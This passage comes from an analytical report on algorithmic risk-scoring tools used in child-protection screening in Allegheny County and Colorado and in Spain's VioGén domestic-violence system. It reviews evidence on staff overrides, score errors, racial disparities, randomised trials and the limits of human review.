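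Agreement also overstates the tool's influence, because staff would have investigated many of these families anyway. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince applied the current scoring method to 31,379 cases from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county had any tool, and compared them with 20,114 cases from late October 2019 onwards. The table shows how often staff investigated, adjusted for the children's age, race, history and other characteristics.

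| Risk category | Before any tool | With the tool | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 33.0% | 25.5% | −7.4 |
| Low, no default | 33.6% | 29.0% | −4.6 |
| Medium, no default | 44.6% | 40.8% | −3.9 |
| High, no default | 52.8% | 51.6% | −1.2 |
| High-risk protocol | 55.8% | 77.2% | +21.4 |

Staff were already investigating more than half of the highest-risk cases without the tool, so the tool and the policies around it account for roughly 21 of the 77 percentage points. The changes were much smaller where staff saw a score with no default, and the change in the "high" category could be due to chance. This suggests the default had more effect than the score. However, the protocols apply to the most extreme scores, which might have changed staff decisions more even without a default.

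It is harder to say whether these changes were improvements. After the county introduced the first version, the share of investigations that led it to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the share leading to services fell from 40% to 32% under the later version. But that share also fell for abuse reports, where the tool plays no part in the decision to investigate, so other changes in policy or practice may explain at least part of the fall.

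The best sign that the tool helped is that, among children whose families staff decided not to investigate, the chance of a new report within 180 days that led to services fell from 6.5% to 3.8%. There was no such fall after abuse reports. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that decisions became modestly more accurate without making children less safe, but they can't separate the tool's effect from that of the policies that came with it. The two periods they compare are also more than three years apart, and the pandemic began in the middle of the second. Assigning the tool at random, as researchers did in Colorado, would have avoided much of this problem.

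Their figures also include overrides, in which supervisors left 928 high-risk cases uninvestigated. In 36% of these cases, somebody reported the child again within 180 days, compared with 40% of the high-risk cases that staff investigated. Courts removed 2.8% of the children in the uninvestigated cases within 180 days, compared with 9.3% of those in the investigated cases. The uninvestigated families therefore looked slightly safer when measured by new reports and much safer when measured by removals, but a child is less likely to come before a judge if nobody has investigated the case.

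Comparing removal rates before and after the tool was introduced avoids part of that problem. Among high-risk children whom staff did not investigate, the share removed by courts fell from 7.1% to 2.8%. Among those whom staff did investigate, it fell proportionally much less, from 12.4% to 9.3%. Supervisors may have become better at choosing which high-risk families not to investigate, although these figures are not adjusted for differences between the two periods.

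In its 2024 summary, DHS said it planned to give screeners feedback on when their overrides improve or weaken performance. That will be difficult because the county rarely learns whether it was right to leave a family alone.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

From the launch until February 2019, the software miscalculated some of its inputs. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with several past reports, for example, might appear to have none. DHS had checked the scores before launch and reviewed monthly quality reports afterwards, but the fault lasted two and a half years.

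De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the fault as a natural experiment, because it altered scores that researchers could not ethically have altered on purpose. They calculated the correct score for each report and compared staff's decisions with both the displayed score and the correct one. They excluded reports with no score, reports that the law required staff to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

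Staff investigated 66% of all reports displayed as mandatory screen-ins, but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly placed in that group. They compensated better for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been sound, because more than half of the underscored families they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

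The results are less impressive as a measure of error-catching. If a flag counts as wrong when the recalculated score would not have triggered it, staff caught 43% of the wrong flags (the 57% they investigated subtracted from 100%). But they also overrode 34% of all flags. Let *x* be the share of flags that were wrong. Then, as shares of all flags:

- overrides of wrong flags = 0.43*x*
- overrides of right flags = 0.34 − 0.43*x*

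The first is larger only if *x* exceeds about 0.4. Most displayed scores were close to the recalculated ones, so *x* was probably lower than that, in which case most overrides went against a correctly calculated flag.

Those overrides were not necessarily mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the risk of removal is only one consideration, alongside the caller's account, any recent investigation and the agency's resources. A supervisor who decides not to investigate a family whose correct score is 19 may have a good reason. The experiment measures how well staff compensated for a calculation error, and cannot show how often they were right about the child.

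It also doesn't show that staff noticed anything wrong with the scores. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could open the records, where the family's history was correct. Screeners who ignored the score and just read the file would have produced much the same pattern. Staff investigated reports that should have carried a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

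This is hard to reconcile with another of the study's findings. Before the launch, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory screen-ins, and afterwards 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool because they saw no change in policy at the time. But if a missing flag made no difference, the flag can hardly explain the rise. The tool's arrival may have changed how staff read the files. According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, the county also narrowed its rules on preliminary visits and reorganised its caseworkers' duties when it introduced the tool.

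The recalculation also has a weakness, because it used later records in which some details had changed, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. If an investigation added damaging information to a file, that information would raise the recalculated score, and staff would appear to have spotted an underestimate when they decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores compared with the fault.

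Even taken at face value, the findings apply to a kind of mistake that is unusually easy to work around, because the screener could open the database that held the missing history. When the software calculates a score correctly but the forecast is wrong, the files may contain nothing that reveals the error. The experiment supports giving reviewers the original records and time to read them, but it provides little evidence about whether they can spot a bad forecast.

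Working around errors case by case also doesn't necessarily reveal their cause. The county later added a way for workers to report scores that looked wrong, which could help it find such a fault sooner.

### Experienced and newer screeners

The staff in the experiment had learned to screen reports without a score, so De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied this question with reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They defined senior screeners as those who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after, and junior screeners as those who had started after it arrived and handled at least 300.

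Senior screeners were far more likely than junior screeners to recommend an investigation when cases had the same displayed score and other recorded features. Junior screeners' decisions tracked the score more closely. This could be automation bias or could mean that newer staff made better use of a helpful score.

The fault provides a better test. Cheng and Chouldechova again found that screeners compensated when the displayed score was too low, and they found no evidence that experience affected how well they did so. This is mildly encouraging, although it does not prove that more and less experienced screeners were equally good. They also warn that agencies with high staff turnover need to preserve the knowledge of people who can work without the tool. As senior screeners leave, decisions may follow the score more closely even if the rules stay the same.

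### Race

The model does not use race as an input. DHS acknowledges that other inputs, such as criminal-justice history, correlate with race and may reflect institutional bias. Researchers' findings on the gap between Black and white children depend heavily on what they compare.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared similar children before and after the county introduced the scores. The adjusted racial gap in investigation rates narrowed from 5.0 percentage points to 3.4, with Black children more likely to be investigated in both periods. The 95% confidence interval for this narrowing runs from −0.2 to 3.3 points, so the change could be due to chance. Allegheny County DHS reports a 32% reduction without giving the interval.

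The evidence is much stronger for the high-risk protocol, where a 7.1-point racial gap in investigation rates practically disappeared because staff investigated more children of both races. The rate rose from 52% to 78% for white children and from 59% to 78% for Black children. This is progress if the extra investigations protected children, but nobody has measured that directly.

The unadjusted figures, by contrast, show the racial gap widening. Before the tool, staff investigated 49% of Black children and 42% of white children in cases where they had a choice. With the tool they investigated 57% and 43%, so the gap nearly doubled, from about 7 percentage points to 13. The adjusted comparison holds the risk category constant, so it tests whether staff treat children with similar scores alike. If Black children score higher on average, investigating most high scorers can widen the overall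 gap even when staff treat children with equal scores alike. The county's decision to start investigating new reports about families with open cases may also have contributed.

Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) used reports that the tool did not affect as a comparison group. According to Allegheny County DHS, they estimate that the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates by 46% overall, and from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8 among the highest-risk reports. They also estimate that the gap in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.2. This method can account for changes that affected every report, such as a general shift in attitudes, but not for policies that applied only to reports on which staff had a choice. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped to build the tool.

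In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) conclude that workers reduced the racial disparities the tool would have produced by itself. Both this and what Rittenhouse and colleagues found can be true, although they sound like opposites. Workers using the tool may have produced a smaller racial gap than workers alone or the tool alone would have.

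| Study | Gap compared with | Result for investigations | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The 19 months before the tool | Slightly lower rate for Black children, slightly higher for white | Nothing else changed at the launch |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Similar children before the tool | Narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 points, possibly by chance | The score is a fair way to judge who is similar |
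| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Reports that the tool did not affect | Narrowed by 46% | Both gaps would otherwise have moved in parallel |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | Black and white children in similar cases, with the tool in use | Case features and exposure to the fault explain the gap | Those features do not themselves reflect bias |
| Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues | The algorithm without workers | Workers narrowed it | The agency would otherwise have followed the scores alone |

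Nobody can tell from these studies what the right gap would be, because the true rate of maltreatment in each group is unknown. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince note that a narrower gap in investigations could therefore mean a wider gap in protection.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes a more basic objection in *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families in This Pennsylvania County*, which is listed in *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a web page of links about the department. The county's own documents support the point in the title that the algorithm contains policy. The threshold of 18 was a choice, and so was displaying the highest score in the household, which cannot fall as a family adds children. The county also chose to use records of publicly funded treatment, and a parent who pays privately for therapy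 may leave no such record.

In its 2024 summary, DHS argues that many of the tool's critics misjudge its effects, and cites the studies showing narrower racial gaps. In discussion groups, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others had raised concerns about the tool. DHS dismisses these concerns as apparently unjustified, noting that the participants had not seen this evidence. It also stresses that staff can always override the tool.

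This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the tool makes staff treat Black families worse than white families with the same score, but it does not justify the threshold or the choice of records. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated reports with high recalculated scores at similar rates in poor and better-off neighbourhoods. That comparison covers only families who already have high scores, whereas the ACLU objects to the choices that determine which families get them.

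## A randomised trial of risk scores in a Colorado child-protection agency

Allegheny County introduced its tool for all eligible reports at once, so researchers had to compare different periods or kinds of report. A child-protection agency in Colorado instead randomised which families' scores its staff could see. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports outcomes for 4,681 children whose cases came up between November 2020 and March 2022. It does not name the county, which is one of the largest in the state.

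The trial also avoids part of the selective labels problem. Hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so Grimon and Mills could follow the children the agency didn't visit as well as those it did.

### The team meeting

A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and a team considers most reports the next weekday morning. Each team has about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. While one looks up the family's history, another types notes into a shared document. During the trial, the meeting went as follows:

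1. Someone reads out the full account of the allegation.
2. One member, typically the supervisor, opens the tool and reads out each child's score.
3. The team discusses the report and notes its reasoning.
4. The members decide unanimously whether to investigate.

As in Allegheny, a score from 1 to 20 predicts the chance of removal from home within two years. That chance is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model relies mostly on the household's past contact with child protection. It does not use the current allegation, and staff could look up nearly all of its inputs.

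The tool summarised the family's past without recommending anything. A high score didn't set a default decision or require a supervisor's sign-off of the kind Allegheny uses. The trial tests whether children fared better when staff had the score. It can't measure how often reviewers corrected the software, because they had no recommendation to override.

When a family first came up, software randomly assigned it to one of two groups, and it stayed in that group if someone reported it again. The tool displayed scores for only one group, and teams handled the other group's cases as usual. Managers encouraged staff to consult the tool but did not require it. Staff recorded a score in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions where one was available, and some teams may have looked at a score without recording it. Grimon and Mills compare all the families whose scores were available with all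 the others, which measures the effect of offering staff a score that they may ignore.

### Fewer injuries, with a wide margin of error

The main measure is a "harm index" that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect. It excludes visits in the first 30 days after the report, because an investigation might itself lead to a doctor's visit. The table gives the index and its parts. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

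| Outcome | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
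| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

Visits of all six kinds fell, but none of the declines is statistically significant on its own. The 21% drop in injuries, the figure given in the paper's abstract, has a 90% confidence interval of about 2% to 39%. Children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not, a difference about nine times as large as the effect of the risk score.

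The result for the index only just reaches conventional statistical significance. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance but not a way to combine them. Most of the alternatives they tried gave similar results. The simplest, which counts each relevant hospital visit once, gives a 13% fall (p = 0.100). Access to the score had its largest effect on the number of children in the worst-affected 1%, which it cut by 60%, or about 20 children (p = 0.004), but Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison either.

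Hospital records are an incomplete measure of harm. They omit neglect that never leads to a hospital visit and the distress an investigation can cause, and they include accidents that no social worker could have prevented. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, which makes it less likely that parents had become more reluctant to seek care. New reports and removals from home did not change significantly, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

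### The same number of investigations, but different families

Staff investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they saw the score. The estimated difference was 0.1 percentage points, plus or minus about four points. They also investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at similar rates, and seeing the scores barely changed this. If the score helped, it must have helped staff choose different families to investigate at each level of risk.

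Two findings support this. Among children staff decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score had been available, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among children they did investigate, the share in whom the investigator discovered an injury rose from 6% to about 11%.

Taken literally, the figures imply that investigations are very effective. Families were assigned at random, so both groups should have faced the same danger at the start. If the children who were not investigated were in less danger when staff had the score, the investigated children must have been in more danger. But hospital visits among the investigated children did not rise to match, so the investigations must have prevented almost all of the extra harm. That is a lot to expect of a visit and any services that follow. The margins of error allow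 for a smaller effect, and chance may have inflated the estimates.

### Race, ethnicity and income

When staff did not have the score, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving food assistance than for other children. All four gaps narrowed when staff had the score, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

| Group | Children in the trial | Gap in harm index without the score | Estimated change in the gap | p-value |
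|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 0.38 | −62% | 0.546 |
| Hispanic | 816 | 0.18 | −82% | 0.164 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | −80% | 0.101 |
| Receiving food assistance | 2,977 | 0.11 | −55% | 0.172 |

Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together. Grimon and Mills have since traced it to an error in how they used their statistical software. They still argue from their estimates that wider gaps by ethnicity, gender and income are unlikely. They start by assuming that every change from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase is equally likely, so their conclusion depends on the same imprecise estimates.

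Without the score, staff investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. There was no clear gap by ethnicity or income. The score reduced the racial gap by an estimated 13 points, but this reduction could be due to chance.

The fall is much larger among children with below-median scores. In the paper's main regression, their gap is 43 points without the score and shrinks by 40 points with it, although the paper's text gives the original gap as 60. The reduction is statistically significant, but it depends on comparing groups with as few as 23 Black children. It is no longer significant when Grimon and Mills run the analysis in the form they had registered in advance, or when they add hospitals' records of race. The trial gives some reason to hope that a low score protects Black families from needless investigation, but a larger trial in a more diverse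 county would have to confirm this.

### What the meeting notes suggest

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes teams typed during their discussions. When the score was available, the share of notes mentioning siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59% (p = 0.059). The share with words about urgency or timing, such as "new" or "prior", rose by 4.3 points from 65% (p = 0.039). They infer that the tool condensed a family's history into a number, freeing staff to think more about what had changed at home.

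This account fits the finding that nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital. Staff may also have considered how much good another visit would do. The agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, and a recently visited family may gain little from a second visit.

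This evidence is suggestive at best. Grimon and Mills chose the word lists to match the ways they thought the tool might redirect attention, and a team might type "prior" simply because someone had read out a score based on the past. Grimon and Mills also say they cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen might have prompted staff to consider the family's history. Discussions did not become noticeably shorter or longer.

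### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined whether to investigate, because the law would not have allowed it. Colorado requires an investigation when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. A high score cannot justify an investigation if the allegation does not legally amount to abuse or neglect.

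Grimon and Mills therefore simulated the missing group with the children whose scores staff had not seen. They ranked these children by score and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30%, the same share as in reality. They then estimated each child's outcome:

| | Tool would investigate | Tool would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the recorded outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
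| Staff did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded outcome |

Nobody knows how much an investigation helps, so the researchers tried a range of assumed benefits, never letting a child's harm fall below the level for no hospital visits. When the assumed benefit was less than one standard deviation, children did better on average in the real group where staff had the score than in the simulation, but the difference was within the margin of error. With larger assumed benefits, average outcomes were about equal.

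The paper's claim that people with the score would outperform automation thus depends on an argument about the assumptions. The top-right cell favours the tool by assuming that no child is harmed when it drops families that staff thought worth investigating. If an automated rule only matches people with the score under that assumption, a real one would probably do worse.

But the assumption is less generous if some investigations harm children, because the simulation leaves out the gain from dropping those. The method also supposes that every investigation has the same underlying benefit. Staff investigated roughly 30% of children at every score, so they and the tool would have disagreed about some 42% of the children (2 × 30% × 70%). For all of these children, the simulation uses an assumed outcome instead of an observed one.

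The simulation is more reliable on which children would have been investigated, because this requires no guess about benefits. If the tool alone had determined investigations, significantly more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than when staff worked without it.

The tool does not use the allegation, which also makes it a weak benchmark for staff. Grimon and Mills tested a hypothetical rule that picks the children who later suffered the most harm. It did better than staff who had the score if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation. No real tool could predict that well, but the result suggests that one with more information might do better than this one did.

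### A mandatory threshold

A more realistic alternative would leave most decisions to staff but require them to investigate every child above a certain score. Allegheny has a milder version of this rule, which allows a supervisor to make exceptions.

To estimate the effect of a threshold that forces an investigation, Grimon and Mills took the children whom staff had chosen not to investigate and sorted them by score. A threshold would first apply to those who scored 20. When staff hadn't seen the score, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so forcing an investigation might well have helped. When staff had seen it, the index was only 0.1 above average. Grimon and Mills conclude that staff who saw the score had already found most of the children in danger, and that a threshold would mainly have added investigations.

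The score could not distinguish between children who all scored 20, so staff must have used something else they knew to choose which of them to visit. This is the trial's best evidence for leaving the decision with people, but it is weak. The drop has a p-value of 0.070, and the comparison uses later harm to estimate how much an investigation would have achieved. An investigation might have helped a child with an average record a great deal and done nothing for one with many hospital visits. The comparison also leaves out the effect on lower-scoring families, who would lose staff time under a threshold if the agency could not carry out more investigations.

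The result also doesn't transfer easily to agencies where staff use the score badly or don't see it. In Grimon and Mills' figures, a threshold looked promising for the group without scores. They also cite a 2024 working paper by Lacey, Rittenhouse and Simon to support the view that investigations can improve children's health. If that holds for families just above a threshold, an agency with weak screening might protect more children by adopting one.

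### One agency, and a tool whose developers ran the randomisation

The county is richer than the national average and 92% white. Colorado requires its agencies to decide in small teams, which may partly explain the benefits. Larger teams seemed to benefit more, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell. The result may not apply in Allegheny, where a single screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor.

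The study also has close links to the people who built the tool. Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped build Allegheny's tool, developed this one with colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand. The centre ran the random assignment and gave Grimon and Mills the results. The study is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, another of the Allegheny tool's developers. Grimon and Mills work at other universities and disclose these links. Before the trial began, they posted their plan on the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials. The hospital records came from a separate body that had not shared them with the developers.

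The random assignment had some errors. The centre's software overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. Another 80 children moved into the group with scores partway through the trial. If none of those 80 had made any of the relevant hospital visits, the effect on the harm index would shrink to 0.04 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.101.

### The Douglas County trial

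An earlier trial in Douglas County, also in Colorado, found smaller effects. The county introduced a similar tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report that staff given the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and treated low-risk cases much as before. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became a little shorter.

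The Douglas trial could not establish whether children were safer when teams saw the score. The county randomised teams day by day, so a family first assessed by a team without the score could be reported again and assessed by a team with it. Repeat reports are common, so the two groups overlapped. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

The trial's advantage is that the county filmed some of the meetings. Eiermann and colleagues, none of whom had helped build the tool, analysed transcripts covering 207 reports. Only some of these reports went to teams with access to the score. The researchers found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and looked again at some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led staff to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the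 child.

Otherwise, staff welcomed scores that matched their view and found middling ones useless. When a score contradicted their view, they explained it away, for example by saying that it relied on old history or left out the current allegation. These were often fair criticisms of the tool, so the behaviour is hard to classify as algorithm aversion. The transcripts, like the larger trial, show no clear relationship between scores and decisions. A count of changed decisions would show almost no effect from the tool, but it would miss any effect on what a team discussed before deciding.

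The score had little opportunity to influence the Douglas teams in that way because they opened it after reaching an initial decision, whereas the teams in the larger trial heard it before their discussion. Opening the score last lets an agency see when the score changes someone's mind, but staff who have already decided may defend their decision when they should reconsider it. The two counties also differed in their training, staff and timing, so comparing them cannot show that the order explains the different results.

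## Domestic-violence risk scores used by Spanish police

In Spain, software called VioGén uses a police officer's answers about a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner to assign her a risk level. The police must then provide the protection attached to that level, whereas the score the Colorado teams saw did not require any action. The interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, officers had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women.

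### From the interview to the level of protection

The current procedure comes from Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), an instruction by the interior ministry's security department that took effect on 30 June 2025 and brought in a revised system, VioGén 2. A first assessment goes as follows:

1. An officer interviews the woman and tries to check her account with other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the man she has reported.
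2. The officer fills in a form, marking each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". The woman never fills it in herself.
3. The software assigns a level: low, medium, high or extreme.
4. The officer keeps that level or raises it.
5. The police start the protective measures for the level and send the assessment to the judge and prosecutor with the case file.

The officer has to complete an assessment before the woman leaves the station, but can redo it for up to 72 hours as more information comes in.

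The form has changed several times. A version described in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* had 35 questions, including whether the violence had escalated in the past six months and whether the woman had told the man she wanted to leave him. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes the formula as a weighted sum of the answers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, called the algorithm simple but declined to disclose the exact formula. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, which estimates the risk of a lethal attack and can raise the risk level automatically.

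The table gives the main measures under the 2025 instruction. Each level also includes the measures for the levels below it.

| Level | For the woman | For the man she reported |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Round-the-clock contact numbers, safety advice, contact in person or by phone | A request to hand over his weapons if he has a licence |
| Medium | A face-to-face interview, occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's school | Periodic checks that he is obeying court orders |
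| High | A discussion about moving elsewhere if police have not found him | Frequent random checks on his movements, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag |
| Extreme | Permanent protection by officers in person | Intensive monitoring until he is no longer an imminent threat |

These measures are compulsory, and officers can add others. If a unit lacks the staff to carry them out, it has to alert whoever can provide them and record the problem. If no incident occurs, officers reassess the case within 72 hours at the extreme risk level, seven days at high and 30 days at medium.

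### Officers can raise the level but not lower it

An officer who has seen the automatic risk level may raise it, based on evidence that the form's indicators don't reflect, but may not lower it. AlgorithmWatch also described upward changes in 2020, and VioGén 2 kept the ban on lowering the level.

The revision removed the lowest of the five risk levels, *no apreciado*, which meant that the assessment had detected no particular risk. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad dropped it partly because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. Such cases are now rated "low", which the instruction defines as the risk an average woman in this population of victims would face. The new label is less misleading, but it does not make the form any better at detecting danger.

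Under the override rule, officers can correct a risk level that is too low but not one that is too high. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 levels are too low and 40 are too high. Even an officer who spotted every error could correct only the 60 that are too low, or 60% of the errors. An officer who raises a correct level creates an error that no colleague can reverse by hand.

The case for this rule is that an underestimate can leave a woman without protection from a man who kills her, while an overestimate wastes police time and subjects a man to closer monitoring than he warrants. The rule also stops an overworked unit from lowering risk levels to reduce its workload. But police time spent guarding one woman isn't available for another, and a police union told The New York Times that some officers have more than 100 victims to look after. Raising a risk level creates compulsory work, which gives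 a busy officer a reason not to do it.

Officers can also get round the rule in ways that would not appear in a count of overrides. An officer who thinks a risk level is too high could reconsider a doubtful "yes" on the form and rerun the assessment, much as some Allegheny screeners reran their tool with altered details. If the level seems too low, the officer could add patrols without changing the level.

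Officers have lowered a risk level at least once. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment in which Spain's National High Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect a woman properly. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, but officers recorded it as *no apreciado* without making further inquiries. She may be Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her in 2016 and whose family won a verdict against the state in 2020. The New York Times attributes González Escarraman's "negligible" rating to VioGén. If the cases are the same, officers made the software's underestimate worse by overriding it, which is the kind of change the one-way rule forbids.

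The rule is hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act's requirement that reviewers can reverse the output of high-risk systems, which include police scores for the risk of becoming a victim of crime. However, Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, doubts that VioGén counts as AI under the Act, because it does not adapt after deployment. That reading can be challenged, because the Act's definition says only that a system "may" adapt. If the reading is right, the Act's oversight rules do not apply to a score that decides who gets police protection, because its formula is too simple to count as AI.

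### Where the 95% figure comes from

The most often quoted figure about VioGén is that officers keep the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch attributed it in 2020 to an unnamed 2014 study. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites Zurita Bayona (2014) as the source. In 2024, officials told The New York Times that police accept the scores about 95% of the time, apparently without dating the figure. They may have had a newer count or been repeating the old one. A 2014 rate would predate the substantial changes the ministry made to the tool in 2019 and 2025.

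Eticas also describes the figure inconsistently, writing in one place that the level stays unaltered 95% of the time and in another that 95% of *officers* chose not to alter it. These claims differ because the changes could all come from a few sceptical officers who often raise levels, or from nearly every officer raising one occasionally.

Eticas infers that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. They may be, but the figure cannot establish this without a count of how many risk levels were too low.

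Where officers can only raise a risk level, the acceptance rate also overstates how often they agree with it. An officer who thinks a woman's level is too high has to keep it, and nobody can raise a level that is already "extreme", so both cases count as acceptance. A breakdown by level would be more informative, particularly the share of low ratings that officers raise, but neither AlgorithmWatch nor The New York Times gives one.

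Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when they have more work. That would be good evidence of automation bias if the cases were otherwise alike. An agency could check by comparing how often officers at the same station override the score in busy and quiet weeks.

### What the homicide files show

The New York Times analysed reports that a Spanish judicial agency had published between 2010 and 2022, and found the risk levels of 98 women whom a partner or former partner later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as negligible or low risk. According to AlgorithmWatch, a leaked judicial document published by the newspaper *El Mundo* in 2014 showed low or non-specific ratings for 14 of the 15 women killed that year who had previously reported the man who killed them.

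Files on women who were killed leave out women who had a low rating and came to no further harm, and women who survived because a high rating brought them protection. Judging the score also requires knowing how many women had each rating. About 83% of the 92,000 active cases in 2024 were in the lower-risk categories. If the ratings had been unrelated to homicide, about 83% of the 98 women killed would have had a low or negligible rating, but the actual share was 56%.

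The 17% of women with higher ratings accounted for 44% of the deaths. This implies that they were killed at nearly four times the rate of the other women, even though the police were giving them more protection. The comparison is rough because it sets a single count of active cases against deaths over many years, and a woman's level can change between assessments. It suggests that the score helps identify women in danger of being killed, but that concentrating protection on the higher levels still misses more than half of those who die.

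The ministry objected that some of the homicides happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. Both are fair reasons not to count every death as a wrong score. But the ministry declined to release the ratings of all 247 women who had been assessed and then killed since 2007, which would have allowed a fuller analysis.

Homicide is hard to predict because it is rare, affecting about 0.03% of the women who have reported violence, according to the ministry. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised on VioGén from the beginning, told AlgorithmWatch that the system should be judged on new assaults instead. The ministry's figures show that about 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% at the low level reported further harm, so the levels are at least in the right order.

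Those percentages don't give the share of wrong scores. If "low" means a risk of about one in seven, that score can be accurate even when the woman is attacked again. A low rate of attacks at the extreme level wouldn't prove that officers had overestimated the danger either, because permanent protection may have prevented attacks. This is a version of the selective labels problem, except that police in Spain do learn about some of the women they protected least, provided those women come back to report, which those who have lost faith in the police may not do.

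### The critics and the developers

VioGén's developers have tested how well it ranks cases. In a 2017 study by López Ossorio and his team, the score had about a 66% to 80% chance of ranking a repeat case above a non-repeat one, compared with 50% for guessing. Eticas objects that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped build it or have ties to the ministry and police. It offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, which never took place. It then carried out an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who have survived domestic violence.

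Eticas could say little about the formula's accuracy without access to the code or data, but its interviews raise doubts about the information officers enter into it. More than 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, and only 35% had been told their risk level. Many women are in shock when they report violence, and may be too frightened or ashamed to describe everything. The current instruction requires police to tell a woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which gives her a chance to correct mistakes.

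Human review also depends on the quality of the answers, because the officer who decides whether to raise the risk level is usually the one who filled in the form. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with part of a shoe rack. She was tired and wanted to get home. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours and staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble, told The New York Times that nobody had interviewed them. A few more interviews might have given the officer the missing evidence, which an instruction to be more sceptical of the software would not have done.

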